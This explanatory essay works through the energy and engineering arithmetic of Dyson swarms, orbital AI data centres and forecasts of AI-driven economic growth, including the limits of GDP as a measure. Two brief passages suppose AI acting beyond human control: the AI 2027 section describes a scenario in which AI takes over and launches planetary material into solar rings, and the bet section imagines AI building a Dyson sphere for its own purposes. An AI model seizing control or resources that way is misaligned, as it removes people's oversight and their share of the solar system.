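The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) to help astronomers find intelligent aliens. He reasoned that any aliens we could detect had probably had industry for millions of years and might use nearly all of their star's energy. Used energy ends up as heat, so their home would be a dark object, roughly as warm as the Earth or somewhat colder, that glowed in infrared light. He used our solar system to show that using this much of a star's energy was possible, but said he was not predicting that it would happen here.

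Dyson assumed a modest growth rate of 1% a year, at which industry would expand by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. He considered using Jupiter as building material. Taking it apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, and its mass could form a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun.

Dyson called the aliens' home an "artificial biosphere" and explained in 1960 that he meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. Science fiction writers imagined a rigid ball around a star, which "wasn't exactly what I had in mind", he said in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*. A rigid, stationary shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to withstand more than 20 times the pressure that perfect chemical bonds could bear. It would also drift, because the Sun's pull on the different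 parts of a uniform shell cancels out and nothing would keep the Sun at the centre. Separate collectors in orbit avoid both problems.

### Forty-four doublings

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26. To match the Sun's output, power use would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 × 10^13, or about 44 doublings. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*. Power use would reach that level after 13 doublings, and the other 31 would have to happen in space.

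| Growth in energy use | Time to match sunlight reaching the Earth | Time to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 910 years | 3,100 years |
| 3% a year | 310 years | 1,000 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 117 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | under 4 years |

Fusion power or power beamed from space wouldn't help much on Earth, because nearly all of the energy would end up as heat. After ten doublings, this extra heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before melting ice and extra water vapour added to the warming.

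Capturing only 1% of the Sun's output would still take more than 37 doublings of energy use, so aiming for less than the whole Sun saves little time. The growth rate matters far more, and energy use has recently grown more slowly than GDP. If energy use grew 1.5% a year, capturing the Sun's whole output would take about 2,000 years.

If the economy doubled every 18 to 36 months, as Binder estimates a fully automated one would, the growth would take 66 to 132 years. But he calculated those doubling times for an economy on Earth, which already has roads, water systems and power stations. Nobody knows whether industry could grow as fast on a planet without air, where it would have to build everything from scratch.

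### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known engineering case is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), by two researchers then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They studied how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculated that launching the probes would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. To collect that energy, they designed a Dyson swarm made from Mercury.

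Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space. Factories there turn it into more collectors, which beam their energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes useful power on Mercury
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material
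- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

Each solar collector can power the launch of material for more collectors, so the total area could grow very quickly. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the first square kilometre of panels could launch about 34 kilograms a second if they stayed in sunlight. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, five years of launches would supply nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of 700-fold growth would take about 30 years and produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury disappearing in the last four years.

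Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable depends mostly on the five years they allow for processing. If processing took one year, each round would be smaller but eight rounds would be enough, so the swarm would take about eight years. If it took 20 years, the swarm would take about a century. They chose five years because it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit, but they didn't work out how long the factories would need.

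They also assumed the hardest technology, self-copying machines and AI, which they expect within the next few millennia. Their two basic premises are that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. The 31 years start only once the machines are working on Mercury. They based the timetable on energy and raw material without checking whether the mining machines could multiply as fast. To remove more than half of Mercury in four years, the machines would have to dig out over a trillion tonnes every second, about ten times what people now extract from the Earth in a whole year.

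Heat is a more serious problem for the timetable. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, points out that the machines would melt. If the swarm sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the heat away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. Even if half the energy went into lifting material, the work would take about 50 years with the surface kept at 4,000 kelvin, and more than 800 years at 2,000 kelvin, which is near the melting point of Mercury's rocks. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, so the work would take up to nine times longer unless most of the processing happened in orbit.

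There may be ways to avoid the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg budget for collectors made of iron half a millimetre thick, but they think a film about 500 times thinner, stretched over stiff struts, is more likely. If the struts were light too, the asteroid belt would contain several times as much material as the collectors needed. Asteroids have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass, so they would be easier to take apart without overheating, although sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury. Dyson suggested another method, spinning a planet faster and faster until its equator flew off. The heat objection therefore rules out the 31-year timetable for Mercury, but it doesn't show that a swarm is impossible.

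### Denain and Ho's three steps

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day. JS Denain and Anson Ho want more of this work, with explicit assumptions about AI. Their July 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives their personal views, proposes three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
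2. Fix some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AI workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

One of the three objections Denain and Ho answer is that people have already done this. They reply that growth models forecast GDP, which is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. Other writers compare industry with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, but the comparison may not hold for AI. Earlier exploratory engineering didn't specify what AI could do. Denain and Ho know of only one public example that does, Binder's design for a solar power system.

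Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. In reply, Denain and Ho point to Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations and to Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before it happened. They admit that they selected these successes and that a list of all the failures might look much worse. Both cases also show only that someone correctly judged what was possible. Clarke expected people to live on and maintain his satellites, and he didn't foresee how much smaller electronics would become.

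The remaining objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. Denain and Ho suggest first asking what a billion AIs could do if each were only as good as the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, much smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, the test is less conclusive, because smarter AIs might still succeed, but people would at least know which extra ability they were arguing about.

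### Applying the steps to a Dyson swarm

For the first step, suppose the goal is a swarm that intercepts 1% of the Sun's output, about 190 billion times the power people use today. For the second, suppose AI matches the best human experts at all mental work and robots can do all physical work. The third step then needs an estimate for each stage.

| Stage | Best estimate available | What is missing |
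|---|---|---|
| Designing the machines | None | How many failed prototypes AI would need |
| Expanding industry on Earth | Binder's 18 to 36 months per doubling | How long it takes to expand chipmaking |
| Sending the first factory | MESSENGER, a NASA probe, took six and a half years to reach Mercury's orbit | The factory's weight |
| Copying the factory in space | 500 years in one detailed design | A tested design and a realistic copying time |
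| Mining and launching material | Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years | Limits from heat and machinery |
| Using the power | None | Who would want so much energy, and for what |

The biggest gap is the self-copying factory that the probes need. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, by analogy with seeds and bacteria, and suggest 500 tonnes as an upper limit. The 500-tonne figure comes from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather fuel so slowly. At that speed, the 31 doublings from the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the Sun's full output would take over 15,000 years. An acorn shows that a very small object can build a large structure, but it doesn't make computer chips or work in a vacuum. A factory that could make all its own parts might weigh far more than 500 tonnes.

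The missing estimates matter most for the fastest forecasts. Ajeya Cotra predicted near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two without mentioning a swarm, but the essay by Epoch AI's writers lists Dyson swarms among the technologies people expect on a similar schedule. Capturing the Sun's whole output within two years would require a doubling every 16 or 17 days from the start. Binder's most advanced solar design could double that fast, but this rate applies only to the power system, and he expected other industries to slow the economy as a whole. AI would also have to finish designing and testing the machines before this growth could begin.

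### AI 2027 and orbital data centres

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains one of the most concrete near-term forecasts. In one of its two endings, AI takes over, and by 2035 it has launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun. At the mass per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, three trillion tonnes, about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass, would make enough collectors to intercept about 7 × 10^18 watts. This is far less than a complete swarm would intercept, but it is 350,000 times the power people use now, an increase of about 18 doublings. If the robot economy took off in 2028, it would have to double about every five months to reach that level by 2035.

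SpaceX has the most ambitious actual plan. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million satellites that would run AI on solar power, calling them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their energy use, and a civilisation at the second level uses the whole output of a star.

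The FCC, the US communications regulator, conditionally approved the network, named Starmind, on 25 November. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would generate up to 250 gigawatts, about 260 times the IT power of Colossus 2 in mid-2026 but little more than 1% of the power people use. The Sun emits about 1.5 quadrillion times as much power as the network would generate.

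| Amount of power | Watts | Doublings left to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 9.5 × 10^8 | 58 |
| Starmind, if complete | 2.5 × 10^11 | 50 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 44 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 31 |
| AI 2027's satellites in 2035 (rough) | 7 × 10^18 | 26 |

Elon Musk's longer-term plans would also fall short of a Dyson sphere. In a February 2026 memo, he proposed launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which at 100 kilowatts per tonne would add 100 gigawatts annually, Telecompetitor reported. He eventually wants to use factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher to add 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year. He said this could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power", according to Universe Today. At 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching even a millionth of the Sun's output would take 380,000 years. Capturing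 a noticeable share would require factories that keep multiplying, which the memo's yearly totals don't include.

Launching even the first million satellites would take an enormous expansion of SpaceX's launch capacity. Fortune (2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that it has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, so a million tonnes a year would be more than 400 times its recent pace. The plan depends on Starship, a reusable rocket. In February, Mogensen wrote in Scientific American that Starship's ability to launch satellites was still largely unproven. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX caught a returning Starship in mid-air in late November, a day after its booster exploded. Satellites also wear out, and if each lasted about five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million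 working.

SpaceX hopes to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. The FCC requires it to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX had asked to be exempt from such deadlines, and its authorisation becomes invalid if it misses them.

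Cooling will be difficult here too. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all of it, though SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) lists radiative cooling as an advantage of orbit. The design has about 110 square metres of radiators, which emit heat from both sides. To shed 250 kilowatts, they would have to run at roughly 100°C, which is hotter than the coolant in most data centres. SpaceX could use less power or larger radiators, but larger radiators add weight.

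Other companies are at a much earlier stage. Starcloud put a single powerful Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025 and used it to run and train language models, according to The Next Web. Google is planning its own test, Project Suncatcher. Starcloud's test shows that AI chips can work in space, but the company launched a finished chip and did not have to make anything there.

### Which coordination bottlenecks remain in space?

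Putting data centres in orbit avoids many of the approvals that slow construction on Earth. A satellite has no neighbours who worry about noise or water, and it needs no grid connection. SpaceX got its main approval in ten months, less than half as long as a grid study in PJM's region usually takes. The FCC rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. One national regulator could overrule these objectors, whereas each town that opposes a data centre on Earth can decide for itself.

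But the approval mainly covers backup radio links, and SpaceX must still coordinate some frequencies with federal agencies, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The company also needs approval of a final debris plan before it can place satellites above 600 kilometres. The project would still depend on chips, rockets and launch sites on Earth, so shortages and permit requirements there would continue to limit it.

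Orbits are also a shared resource. About 17,000 satellites are now in orbit, and a million more would multiply that total about 60-fold. If they all shared the same orbits and nobody steered, close approaches would rise in proportion to the number of pairs of satellites, about 3,600-fold. Operators can steer satellites and spread them over different altitudes, but they have to share accurate positions and agree on who moves. This is easier for one company managing its own satellites than for rival companies or governments.

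There is much more room around the Sun, and a single AI system could plan all the orbits of a swarm of collectors. Rival builders would still have to agree on who gets the best orbits, because collectors closer to the Sun would shade those behind them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming Mercury as territory, but doesn't clearly settle who may keep what they mine there.

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would replace the Earth's sunlight with infrared waste heat, which can't keep plants alive. The builders could let the Earth's share of sunlight through by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, for example by turning collectors edge-on as they passed in front of the planet, but everyone else would have to trust them to do it. Governments could threaten to withhold chips and launches while the swarm depended on supplies from Earth, but this threat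 would no longer work once factories in space could make everything the swarm needed.

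## What the growth forecasts say and what GDP leaves out

Most published growth forecasts cover the next 5 to 25 years, so they stop long before industry moves into space. They are hard to compare because some forecasters report only the growth that AI adds, while others report all growth.

### Comparing the forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates published since 2023. Its main column is meant to show the growth AI adds, but two of the largest figures, 30% from Epoch AI's GATE model and 18% from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, are total growth according to Cunningham's own summaries.

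The table below separates the two measures. It also includes three scenarios for 2030 from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. Where a forecast gives only one measure, the other is calculated by assuming that growth without AI would be 2% a year in rich countries and 3% worldwide.

| Forecast | Date | Period | Points added by AI | Total growth | Key assumption |
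|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Ten years, US | 0.07 | about 2.1% | AI profitably affects 4.6% of tasks |
| OECD | June 2025 | Ten years, US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 | about 2.4 to 3.3% | Wide adoption in finance and other knowledge work |
| Anthropic, modest | September 2026 | 2030, US | 0.4 | 2.4% | AI is used for 4% of tasks |
| Anthropic, substantial | September 2026 | 2030, US | 3.4 | 5.4% | AI is used for 12% of tasks |
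| Anthropic, extreme | September 2026 | 2030, US | 13.4 | 15.4% | AI is used for 30% of tasks |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Full automation within 20 years | about 16 | about 18% | Machines eventually do all work |
| GATE | March 2025 | 2035, world | about 27 | about 30% | Investors pay for enough computing to automate most tasks |

Acemoglu and the OECD forecast productivity rather than GDP, so their totals are approximate. The totals also assume that people work as many hours as they would without AI.

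Acemoglu's model is similar to that of Korinek and colleagues. In both, AI makes some tasks cheaper, so their results differ mainly because of their inputs. Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with 20% of American tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his model, AI cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%, which lowers the total cost by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade.

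In the extreme scenario, AI is used for 30% of tasks by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on them. Total factor productivity ends up 13% higher than it would have been without AI, and GDP 32% higher, mainly because the economy also has 56% more capital. The increase in capital depends on how fast firms can build data centres and other equipment. If capital were much harder to expand, GDP would be only 21% higher.

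Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The 15.4% figure is growth in a single year when AI is spreading quickly, and that rate would be hard to sustain. The model has no robots, so AI can at most take over all cognitive work. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, though the researchers say this is probably a lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

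Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also built a model with Tonetti that put growth at little more than 2% in 2040. The two papers are compatible because the earlier one extends the historical pace of automation, while this one examines a scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work within four years.

The people who build the models don't always believe the results. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive, and he is unsure about the model itself.

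Leaders of AI companies have also suggested growth rates, based on personal judgement rather than an economic model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested total growth of 3 to 5% a year, while Amodei, another co-founder, has talked about 10 to 15%. Their figures differ by a factor of about three, even though both see the same unreleased AI models.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

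*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on the question. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average to complete.

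Respondents first gave their overall forecasts for the American economy. They then gave separate forecasts for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- With moderate progress, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
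- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish projects in months or days that used to take years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid-progress scenario therefore comes close to transformative AI. On average, economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

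The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in real GDP.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5% a year two decades later. The American economy grew slightly faster than that between 1951 and 1973. By 2050 GDP would be about 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast.

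The economists are much less sure about growth in this scenario than one would guess from their median forecast. Their typical range for 2045–49 is 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth above 7%. The AI specialists' range is 2.3% to 9.3%.

Economists and AI specialists differ much less as groups than their best-known members do. Kevin Bryan, who co-wrote the survey, places Acemoglu and Amodei near opposite ends of the range. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the median AI specialist gives a forecast much closer to the median economist's than to Amodei's.

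The groups disagree most about the distant future and about who will benefit. At the 5.3% annual growth AI specialists forecast, the economy would double in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at the economists' 3.5%. But if progress is rapid, AI specialists expect a typical household to earn $95,000 in 2050, while economists expect $100,000. The specialists also expect workers to receive 40% of national income, where economists expect 45%, and unemployment to reach 8% instead of 6%.

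### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham has argued that people forecast different growth rates mainly because they expect different progress in AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking how much of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each source. For growth in 2025–29, the spread breaks down as follows:

1. About 84% comes from individual economists being unsure of their own forecasts.
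2. About 16% comes from economists disagreeing about what a given level of AI would do to growth.
3. About 0.3% comes from economists disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is.

A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* attributes about 5% to disagreement about AI's capabilities. But most of that 5% is individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen rather than disagreement between them.

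The result is strong evidence that these economists disagree more about the economy than about AI, but it may not apply to the wider dispute. Disagreement about which scenario is likely explains little of the spread in their forecasts, partly because they expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.0% with slow progress, a gap of only 1.3 percentage points. Among people who expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is would explain much more of the spread. Respondents may also have imagined different futures under the same label, with some expecting AI to barely reach the rapid scenario and others expecting it to go far beyond.

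### Who answered, and what they assumed about adoption

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. The economists who did were younger than those invited, more often European and less often highly cited, and only two came from the group of very well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented regions and levels of experience, which hardly changed the results. The weighting can't correct for other differences, such as the interest in AI it takes to spend eight hours on a survey about it.

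The survey may also have nudged people towards ordinary growth rates, because it showed them charts of the historical record as they answered. A survey of 10,980 American adults by Korinek and colleagues in August 2026 suggests how much the answer depends on what people are asked. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, and put the answers into their model. The median result had GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, which implies average growth of about 3.7% a year over the five years to 2030. Members of the public who were asked directly about growth over the same period in the earlier survey said 2.4%.

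The two surveys had different respondents, and AI improved between them. Even so, the gap suggests that many people expect capable AI without working out what it would do to GDP, or they may expect obstacles that aren't in the model.

The scenarios deliberately do not specify how widely AI is adopted, so respondents could assume that laws, habits or the difficulty of reorganising firms would keep capable AI out of use, and many did. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI for only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

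The 3.5% figure therefore reflects a forecast that society will be slow to adopt very capable AI. It doesn't show how fast an economy would grow if firms used AI wherever it was as good as a person. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does 60% of the work it is capable of, and growth averages about 8% a year over the five years to 2030, even without robots.

The survey closed before AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so its respondents might now think rapid progress more likely. Even so, their growth forecasts might not change much. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but Karger and colleagues found that its economic forecasts differed little from those in the earlier survey.

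### How a richer world can have slower growth

All of these forecasts use real GDP, which becomes a less reliable measure when the things people buy change a lot. Its growth rate is a weighted average:

growth of real GDP = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here g is the growth in the quantity of each good and s is that good's current share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. When a good becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, producing more of it adds almost nothing to GDP.

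Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who also worked on the Karger survey, thinks this can separate growth from prosperity. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows only 1% a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend more of their money on music.

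Suppose music soon takes 90% of spending and stays there. Growth is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4% a year, and after 20 years real GDP has risen by 32%. Without the invention, it would have grown 5% a year and risen by 165%. The people with music have as much food as they would have had without it, and concerts too, but their measured GDP is half as large.

This resembles the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly. But in the usual weak-link story, the slow task holds back the final product. In Trammell's example, nothing holds back food production, and the slow-growing good is an extra that people value.

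Two economies with exactly the same goods can also have different real GDPs because their histories differ. If the musicians later stopped playing, real GDP would fall further, even though people would have only food again, and as much of it as if music had never existed.

GDP would avoid these problems if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every level of income. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on basic food than a poor family does. People also benefit less from each additional unit of the same good, so they turn to new goods.

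Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so the supply of old stories has in a sense already exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell suggests that a similar pattern, in which people move on to new goods as old ones become abundant, may help explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for more than a century.

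He accepts that GDP is normally a good guide. People in countries with high GDP usually live better than people in countries with low GDP, and people today live better than their ancestors did. But these comparisons don't show that the faster-growing of two possible futures is better.

Trammell still takes explosive growth seriously. He finds it a powerful argument that robots able to make everything, including more robots, would multiply very fast. He compares them to octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, but that figure is a weak guide to industry because it counts eggs, and hardly any of the young survive. Allowing for permanent shortages and the effect of new goods, he thinks growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times today's rate, roughly the usual threshold for explosive growth.

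### New goods and the "AI economy"

GDP also measures new goods poorly for the simpler reason that it records what people pay for a product, not what the product is worth to them. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836. An antibiotic that now costs a few dollars might have saved him. He would presumably have given most of his fortune for it, but a course of antibiotics adds only a few dollars to GDP.

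Amodei's forecast for medicine could run into the same problem. If AI produced cheap cures for common diseases, people would live longer and buy less hospital care, so spending on health might even fall.

Economists can partly correct for this. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product for a while, which puts a value on free services such as online maps. Statisticians could also count home cooking and other unpaid work. But Trammell points out that these corrections don't help in the string-quartet example, where GDP misleads even though everything has a price.

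AI shows how much measured economic growth depends on quality adjustments and each sector's share of spending. One estimate puts growth in the American "AI economy" at about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold, when better AI is counted as more AI. If buyers spent a constant 0.1% of GDP on AI, this would add only about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth; at a constant 1%, it would add about 3.4 points. A sector can therefore grow at almost a hundred times the threshold rate for explosive growth while the economy as a whole grows at an ordinary rate.

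Even these contributions depend on people buying AI for their own use. When a company buys it to write software or answer customers, GDP counts only the final products the company helps to make. If its customers get neither more products nor better ones, the AI adds nothing to GDP, however much it has improved.

The 2,600% figure also depends on how the quality adjustment works, because no single number describes the improvement for all users. A mathematician may find this year's AI hundreds of times more useful than last year's, while someone who only wants an email corrected may not notice the difference.

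### A bet on energy and GDP

The online post *Which occurs first* describes its author's bet with Professor Gabe Weil that people will build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, before real GDP rises fivefold. At the 3.2% a year that the American economy has averaged since 1929, a fivefold rise would take about 51 years.

The bet defines a "Dyson sphere" as human energy use above 17 exawatts, about a million times today's level but only about a 22-millionth of the Sun's output. Even so, energy use would have to double about 20 times before GDP had doubled two and a half times.

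A commenter objects that building such a thing would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold. That isn't necessarily true of real GDP. If energy and the industries that supply it stayed at 10% of spending and the rest of the economy didn't grow, each doubling of their output would raise GDP by about 7%, and 20 doublings would raise it only fourfold. At 12% of spending, GDP would grow more than fivefold before the 20 doublings were complete.

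Weil is still more likely to win the bet. Solar collectors would count towards GDP as investment, and a project this large would probably take up much more than 12% of spending while it lasted. For Weil to lose, the rest of the economy would also have to barely grow for decades. Weil could lose if AI systems built the Dyson sphere for their own purposes, outside any market, because statisticians would then have no prices to value it with.

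### Which disagreements are about the world?

Economists who forecast slow growth do so mostly because of what they expect to happen, not because of how GDP is measured. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects firms to use AI profitably for few tasks, and the economists in the Karger survey expect slow adoption. Better statistics wouldn't reconcile them with people who expect AI to do most work within a few years. Binder and his critics likewise disagree about how fast factories can copy themselves, which anyone could check by counting machines or measuring the energy they use.

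Weak links can hold back living standards, or only measured GDP growth. If a shortage of electricians stops builders from finishing houses, people have fewer houses, whatever the statistics record. But some scarce things are valuable in themselves, such as unspoilt beaches, historical objects and the company of other people. If the rich world spent most of its money on these, GDP might grow slowly even as energy, medicine and manufactured goods became almost free. Trammell points out that banning paid human work and beach rentals could then make GDP growth explode, although it would leave people worse off.

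He doesn't think any single number could replace GDP. Energy use would show how quickly people are using up the resources available to them. For living standards, he and Jones propose measuring how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying implicitly values their life at $10 million. People whose lives have become much better should be willing to give up more of their other spending to stay alive.

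Some forecasts can be tested without an overall measure. Researchers could test Amodei's prediction for medicine directly against death rates and the number of curable diseases, even if the new treatments were so cheap that they hardly appeared in GDP.
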